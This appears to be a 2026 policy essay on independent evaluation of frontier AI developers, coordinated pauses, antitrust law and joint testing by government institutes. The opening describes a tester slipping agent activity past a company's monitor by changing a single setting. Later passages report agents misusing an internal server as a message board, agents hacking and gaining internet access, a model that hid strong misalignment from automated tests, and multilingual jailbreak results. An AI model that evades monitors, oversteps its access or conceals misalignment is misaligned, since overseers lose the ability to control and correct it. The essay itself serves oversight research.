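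A tester with access to live systems can try the safeguards directly. Anthropic's monitor covered only activity that appeared to come from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. METR's researcher found that changing a single setting made an agent's activity appear to come from elsewhere, so the monitor ignored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A bug also caused the monitor to miss the work of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours of hearing about it. A questionnaire would probably not have revealed either flaw, because the people filling it in did not know about them.

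### Grading how far an audit can be trusted

Even a tester working inside a company sees only the systems that the company points out or that the tester thinks to look for. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Their lowest level, AAL-1, matches best practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it for frontier AI in general. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the company as a whole, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

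By these standards, the Frontier Risk Report probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR assessed whole companies and used a good deal of non-public information, but it relied on the companies' word for some important points. A grade like this would give readers much more information than the word "independent". Brundage and colleagues also recommend that each finding list its assumptions and expire when they no longer hold, which can happen within days or weeks. METR's findings about February and March were about two months old when they were published.

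The grades measure how well an auditor has checked a claim, which is of little use if the claim means little. Cotra (2026), who helped to lead the Frontier Risk Report, makes an objection of this kind in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies do not make structured claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute. Charnock and colleagues give a supporting example. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model known as Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. An auditor could have truthfully certified that Anthropic ran those tests correctly, but the certificate would have been badly misleading.

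Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can argue about what it means. Brundage and colleagues expect much of it to stay confidential. Cotra seems right about loss of control, because nobody yet knows what a good test for it looks like. The case for confidential audits is stronger for ordinary security, such as who can copy a model's parameters, because auditors in other industries have long checked such things.

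### Assessors inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which outside testers work in the developer's offices with about the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. They recommend that the assessments run continuously and that testers publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The testers would control the text, and the developer could redact only sensitive information. Serious problems would go to a named senior employee and then, if unresolved, to the board. As the practice matures, the worst problems would go to a government body.

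Other industries already have embedded inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners keep a permanent presence at the largest American banks. Those inspectors have legal authority, while embedded AI testers depend on the developer's permission. Charnock and colleagues admit several times that surprise visits, reports to government and other arrangements that would make testing more credible would also make developers less willing to volunteer.

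The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive this access, and named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

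The fullest trial so far is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, the figure AP (2026) led with, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. One measure, based on a benchmark index, gave 1.9 for Anthropic's own models and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

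Readers had little chance to judge the estimate themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

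The rule that Charnock and colleagues propose might have made little difference here. It would forbid a developer to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it makes an exception for sensitive information, and Anthropic's stated reason was commercial. A study of how fast a company is progressing will nearly always rely on facts that the company's rivals would like to have. Embedding gave METR much better evidence but left the public relying on METR's judgement, which is what worries Cotra.

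### Licensed verifiers

The most recent of these proposals is for independent verification organisations, which are licensed groups of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. It would give a public body a say in who does the testing. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, support the idea but warn that enthusiasm for it has grown faster than work on its design. They are also wary of embedding, arguing that evaluation will serve developers' purposes as long as it happens on their terms.

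In September 2026, California passed a law under which a state agency can designate such organisations if they show expertise, independence and documented methods, though no developer has to use one. Connecticut plans a pilot with up to five, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require large developers to have a licensed verifier assess them every six months. A licence establishes that a verifier is competent and gives the public somebody to complain to, but it doesn't give the verifier access. Unless developers are required to provide access, a licensed verifier is in much the same position as METR was in May.

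Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version of a system and to stated uses and conditions. No finding would apply to a developer in general, so a company could not advertise itself as "verified" because one product had passed. But METR's most important conclusions in May were about how four companies run their agents, across many models and tasks. A licensed verifier could perhaps treat a company's internal use of agents as the service under review, though it would have to revisit its finding each time the company started using a new model.

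They also want verifiers to cover everyday uses, such as a model that screens job applicants. There are good reasons for this, but it would draw on the same small pool of testers.

### Why developers limit access

Anthropic gives the usual two reasons for keeping information from the public, that it could help attackers or rivals. It counts details of computing power and training among its commercial secrets. Visitors who work on site add to the risk because they may overhear things unrelated to their assessment. Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer can issue its own laptops, log what testers do, keep them away from unrelated work and make them wait before joining a competitor. They point out that a tester under such rules may be less of a risk than an employee who is free to leave for a rival.

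This is a good answer to the fear of leaks, but it does not help with publication, because rivals can read a published report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full text to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, who can act on it, and giving the public a summary.

Attackers also target testers. Thieves stole a key from METR in March 2026 and ran up a large bill on public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and now spends more on security (METR, 2026). Developers have some reason to hesitate before sending their secrets to a small nonprofit, which is an argument for having testers work on site, where the secrets can stay on the developer's machines.

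Lawyers also worry that a developer that invites testers in may create evidence for a future lawsuit, a risk it could avoid by refusing. After a breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the forensic report that a security consultant had prepared. Contracts can require a tester to warn the developer of any such demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but developers that volunteer will still be at a disadvantage unless every developer has a duty to allow testing.

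Testers face legal risks because trying to defeat a company's security can look like an attack. Charnock and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. But that contract would not bind third parties, whose systems an agent might damage if it escaped during a test. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to also protect auditors who follow established good practice.

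### Money and staff

Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the autumn study but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR lists access and free model use among the things AI companies have provided for its research. Even a tester that takes no fee depends on companies to invite it back, and METR had already conceded after the July investigation that this affected some of its drafting decisions.

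Commercial auditors would face this pressure as well as the usual pressure to keep a client. Charnock and colleagues propose banning payments that depend on the findings and rotating staff, although newcomers would have to learn each company's systems. Kalkar and colleagues look at ways to separate the payer from the evaluator, including a common fund. If developers had to pay into the fund and could not choose their evaluator, an evaluator would not lose income for writing a harsh report.

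Finding staff may be harder than finding money. METR used two and a half full-time staff to study one question at one company. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment of at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models are aligned with what their developers intend. If each area needed two and a half staff per company, covering the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would take about 30 people. Covering all twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025 would take about 90. These figures are rough, and a team that knew a company well might cover more than one area. But some of the work requires the skills of a senior alignment researcher, and the developers compete for those people too.

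### A consortium across borders

All four companies in the Frontier Risk Report are American, and METR is based in Berkeley, California. Outside testing was already concentrated in the United States in 2023, when *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues) identified six outside organisations that tested frontier models for large-scale risks. Five were American and the sixth, Apollo Research, was British. There are more testers now, and METR also works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. But the organisations with deep access are still mostly American or British.

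Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of developers and outside testers that would set priorities for evaluations, delegate the work to accredited testers and develop standards. They argued partly that a central body would reduce the number of relationships to manage. If ten developers, ten testers and ten governments each dealt separately with every member of the other two groups, there would be 300 relationships, compared with 30 through a central body. They also hoped that a consortium could organise a joint response when a test revealed something dangerous, and help testers share what they learn.

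A consortium could help with several of the problems METR faced. Its accreditation might let a tester from India or Brazil into an American company without negotiating from scratch, and a government might trust a finding more if one of its own nationals had seen the evidence behind it. But developers would also be members, and they would have an interest in lenient standards and in who gets accredited. Accreditation also would not guarantee access, because a company that redacts evidence to keep it from domestic rivals will be at least as careful with a tester from a country it regards as a competitor.

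This matters most for China, whose developers make the best open-weight models and took no part in METR's assessment. Anyone can download those models and test them more thoroughly than an outside tester can test most American models. But testers cannot learn from the parameters how a company monitors its own agents or what it is running in-house. To learn that, they would have to work inside a Chinese company, with its consent and probably the Chinese government's, and American companies would no doubt be asked for the same access in return.

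## Agreements between rival developers to pause or share warnings

When a tester finds a dangerous ability in one company's model, rival models probably have it too or soon will. If only that company stops work, a less careful one may overtake it. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers stop together. In 2026 two leading developers paused and the heads of several companies endorsed slowing down, but each company made its own decisions about pausing. Competition law explains less of this lack of coordination than many people think.

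### From a failed evaluation to resumption

Alaga and Schuett's scheme starts with evaluations for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design a biological weapon. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those it already sells, and publishes no related research. Other developers then learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Next, the first developer isolates the failed model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the developers reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

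Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models count as similar. A pause could cost a developer billions of dollars, so Alaga and Schuett want pauses to be rare, but a threshold for failing that is too high will let a dangerous model through. Similarity could depend on a model's size, design, training data or computing power. A developer that wanted to continue could claim its model was different, and rivals could not check this without seeing details the developer keeps secret. Participants would also have to stop releasing open-weight frontier models, because they could not recall them.

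The July incident might not have triggered the scheme. Alaga and Schuett mainly address what a model can do, but people in July were alarmed by what the agents did without instructions. Alaga and Schuett note that much of their reasoning also applies to tests of a model's alignment. An agreement written today should probably also count serious incidents as triggers.

### Four ways to organise a pause

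The scheme's four versions differ mainly in who can make a developer stop. The first relies only on public pressure. Developers publish their evaluation results, outsiders comment on them, and whistleblowers may reveal that a company has skipped a test. Alaga and Schuett like this version least, because developers may care more about money and prestige than about embarrassment.

The second version is a contract among the developers. They hire a third party to run the evaluations, and they agree to notify one another of failures and to pay a penalty if they refuse to pause. An independent arbitrator settles disputes. But a developer with a very profitable model could pay the penalty and continue, because courts in many countries rarely force a company to do what it promised. A penalty tied to revenue would make refusing to pause more expensive.

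In the third version, each developer signs a separate agreement with the same auditor. The auditor tests every developer's models, tells the others when one fails and decides when work may resume. Alaga and Schuett consider this close to the best compromise between what is desirable and what is feasible. In 2023 they could name only one organisation able to fill this role, ARC Evals, which later became METR. METR now has a team with employee-like access at Anthropic and an access agreement with OpenAI, so it is already well placed to act as a shared auditor. But neither company is publicly known to have given METR the power to alert rival developers or order a pause.

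The fourth version is a law that requires evaluations and pauses and lets a regulator investigate and fine developers. Alaga and Schuett think governments should eventually adopt such a law, but they expect this to take time and think developers will lobby for weaker rules.

Developers could also abuse a pause. A company in the lead might raise a false alarm to hold back its competitors, and one that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. To prevent this, Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. A shared auditor would also help, because a developer could not then declare a failure on its own.

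### How a race affects safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to show why developers might cut corners even when they know the danger. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

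A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who builds the safe AI when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level, s, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(e*n*), and no team then has a reason to change its choice. If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

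If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team wins. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake it.

With two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

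| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, the danger rises from 33% to 42% when teams learn their rivals' capabilities. In the last row, the same knowledge lowers it from 56% to 42%, because with less enmity a lead of only 0.5 is enough for the leader to take full precautions. In every row, the danger is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities. More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the figures in the first row become 60%, 67% and 67%.

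### What developers should tell each other

The model gives developers a reason to be careful about sharing news of who is ahead, but little reason not to share warnings. In the model, teams already know exactly how much risk they run and cannot learn an easier way to be safe, but real developers can. If OpenAI tells a rival that agents used an internal software server as a message board, the rival can check its own servers and learns almost nothing about OpenAI's progress.

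A notice that a model failed a test for biological weapons alerts rivals to a danger but also reveals how capable the model is. An auditor could leave out the developer's name, but the others might guess it because there are so few companies at the frontier.

The model is also too simple in ways that matter for a pause. Its teams race once for a single prize and cannot make binding promises, while real developers compete over many releases and can learn from one another's accidents. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that teams on better terms might agree to take fewer risks, and that secrecy can interfere with the trust this requires. Developers can hardly verify a pause, the most obvious way out of the race, without learning something about each other's progress. This conflicts with the model's implication that they should keep their capabilities secret.

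Complete secrecy is unrealistic because developers advertise what their systems can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the model, rivals who know they are close take large risks.

### The pauses of 2026

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules for slowing AI development if necessary, because no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate pause. Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face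 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune on August 18 that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. Around the start of September, Anthropic said it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause followed two incidents involving Anthropic's own models.

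These pauses were narrower than the ones Alaga and Schuett had in mind, which would also stop the release of similar models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Within a week, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*.

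On September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The essay proposes that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already objected to slowing down.

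On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its parameters.

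The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay, which Amodei calls "very substantial", will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that the delay has so little effect because Anthropic has not stopped its research and development, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also suggests that Anthropic lost less of its technical lead through the delay than Amodei implies. It does not measure what Anthropic does with the time, and six weeks of security work before the next model exists could be worthwhile even if capabilities hardly slow down.

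Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if developers kept to this throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They point out that researchers would still have the previous model during the wait, and that it is only slightly worse.

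### Whether any rival followed

By early December, no other developer appeared to have matched Anthropic's delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that OpenAI also wants to pace, but it does not seem to have postponed a model in response. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused within weeks of each other in the summer, each after trouble with its own models. Both companies had therefore taken the second step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but no developer had taken the third. The letter may have made those pauses easier to announce, as some in the industry believe.

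Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. Anthropic's stated position is different. According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the company said in June that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Good verification might be enough if its rivals feel the same way, but a pause also needs penalties if some would rather keep going while the others stop. We can't tell from the September 12 statements which is true, because they committed nobody to anything.

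Many developers also worry about companies that would never join. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months, so stopping completely for six weeks would use up about a ninth to a quarter of it. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought this concern was overblown, partly because they expected pauses to be short and American export controls to hold China back. They also thought fear of the Communist Party would discourage Chinese companies from building frontier language models, which turned out to be wrong. If Chinese developers stay outside, a pause among American companies will have to be short, or governments will have to agree on a pause between themselves.

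### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers already have a channel for warnings in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined by November 2025, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). The Forum also runs a fund for independent safety research.

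In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A vulnerability might be a trick that gets past several companies' safeguards, and a threat might be a group trying to steal a model. Warnings about both can help the recipient without revealing much about the sender's progress. News of a worrying capability could reveal more, which is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues warn about, but a rival may need that news to prepare.

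Sharing is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details of how it works. Outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members have sent, how quickly they sent them or whether anyone acted on them. There are good reasons to keep the warnings confidential, but the Forum could publish the number sent each year and the typical delay without helping attackers.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI used the Forum in June or early July, when its staff knew that agents were misusing an internal server. Even if it had, the warning might not have reached Hugging Face, which was not on the 2025 list of members. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers were not on the list either. A group of the largest American developers can warn the companies most likely to have the same problem, but it is badly placed to warn outsiders whom the problem could harm.

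Members can also work together directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models. Felstead notes that both tested only models that were already public, so neither company got an early look at the other's upcoming releases.

### When a joint pause breaks American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the companies' justifications. A promise by rival developers to stop building and releasing models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

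Felstead applies this to Alaga and Schuett's four versions. A developer that independently decides to pause runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement. A contract among developers runs a high risk of being held illegal per se. A shared auditor with objective tests gives the companies a better case for being judged under the rule of reason, but one developer's failed test would still hold back another's products. If a statute requires the pause, complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

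The clear commitments, notices and penalties that would make a pause effective are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Even if developers persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason, they might still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

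The first such lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI products are suing the companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. The subscribers argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

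The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and courts do not infer one merely because competitors behave alike. The lack of any matching pause should help the companies, but it may not fully protect them, because an agreement can be illegal before anyone carries it out.

Commercial pressure is a more likely reason than antitrust law that no rival followed Anthropic. Any of them could have decided alone to delay a model, with little legal risk. Fear of antitrust law may have discouraged a firm agreement, which a cautious company might want as assurance before it stops. But several companies' leaders said publicly that the industry should slow down, and then did not use the lawful means they already had.

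### Sharing warnings, and the law in Europe

Sharing safety information carries much less antitrust risk for competitors than agreeing to pause. American courts usually apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information, and the risk depends largely on what the companies exchange. Sharing a description of a security flaw is easy to defend, but sharing prices, launch dates or plans for future models is not, because rivals could use that information to compete less. Alaga and Schuett therefore advise a developer that reports a dangerous capability not to mention its own plans to pause or encourage others to pause. This reduces the legal risk of the warning, but the recipients don't learn whether the sender has paused.

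Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them void. It also covers looser coordination between companies, and companies that violate it can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The article applies to a developer based in California if the agreement affects the European market.

European law allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it from a substantial part of the market. A joint safety test could plausibly qualify. A pause would have more trouble meeting the last condition, because it works best when every leading developer joins, which also leaves the least competition.

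### What governments could change

In September, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between companies "or at least" enabled them. Companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions.

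A joint pause warrants suspicion because it would spare the leading companies expensive competition, and they could set its terms to suit themselves. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose structured talks on safety instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation or whether companies need clearer guidance from the agencies.

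New antitrust guidance would be the easiest change. The Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Felstead proposed in Lawfare that the agencies use new guidelines to promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies set a precedent in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement about AI would probably give developers enough protection to share warnings. It would give them less protection for a pause, because guidelines do not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

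Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might offer more protection. It lets the president bring competitors together to make voluntary agreements for national defence, and gives participants a defence against federal and state antitrust suits. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The attorney general must first find, after consulting the head of the FTC, that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. It is unclear whether a law meant mainly to increase supply could cover an agreement to limit it, and officials who see the idea as a way for established companies to shield themselves from competition seem unlikely to try.

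Congress could instead require developers to pause when their models cross certain thresholds. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full halt but wants a law that would let the government block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. It would also make developers wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem and, unlike an exemption, would bind American developers that do not want to slow down.

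## Joint testing by government institutes

A law that lets a government block a dangerous training run is only as effective as the tests that identify the danger. If an American institute finds a model dangerous and a Japanese one finds it safe, neither government has much reason to follow the other. Government testing institutes from nine countries and the European Union have worked on this problem through the International Network since 2024. Their three joint exercises showed that competent testers can easily get different results from the same model.

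### A forum with no power to compel

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced plans for an institute to test AI models. *U.S., U.K. AI Safety Institutes to jointly develop tests* (Hemmadi, 2024) reports that the two countries agreed in April 2024 to share researchers and information. By then, eight developers had promised Britain access. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which declared a "shared ambition" to build a wider network. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members, and that Kenya became a member without having signed it. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea,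 the United Kingdom and the United States.

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, American officials hoped it would help avoid a "patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes a "forum" for technical experts and sets out plans for research, testing, guidance and inclusion, each qualified with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". No member has to test a model, share a result or act on one, and the Network cannot demand anything from a developer.

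In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names, and the Network's new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. The American institute now says in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

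### Three institutes test one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise, a pilot, in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage does not answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU covers fourteen languages, and the model did best in English.

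The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. This did not matter for the pilot, because they wanted to find out whether they would get the same scores. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these results:

| Institute | GSM8K, first score | GSM8K, after correction | SQuAD2.0 |
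|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step through the maths problems. Singapore's score was 6.5 points below the American one, so the teams compared their code and logs. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model write.

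The SQuAD2.0 gap came from differences in prompting, not from an error. The American team asked the model to reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Each score is a fair measurement of something slightly different. But if the benchmark had measured a dangerous ability and a law had set the limit at 80, the model would have exceeded the limit in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean ones.

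### Ten languages

For the second exercise, Singapore led tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts covering five categories of harm: privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but does not identify which model was which.

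Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in the other languages.

The institutes also had a third model grade the responses, because human grading is slow and expensive. This AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common type of disagreement, a response opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be DNA tested. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations and explained what the test would need. The judge passed this answer, but the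 human reviewer failed it.

Some disagreements came from differences in law rather than from the graders. Canada's institute wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to make the model infringe the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Even if testers agree on how to run such a prompt, the correct response depends on the country's law.

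More recent results also suggest that safeguards are weaker outside English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 75 harmful prompts in six languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 out of 375 in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but software translated the prompts and graded the responses, and the Network had found problems with both practices.

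Britain led a separate set of cybersecurity tests in the second exercise. This time the institutes agreed on prompts and software before they began, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### Testing agents

The Network published its third exercise in July 2025, during a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise was the largest so far and the first to focus on agents. Eight countries and the European Commission took part. The United States did not, although the testers used its version of one benchmark.

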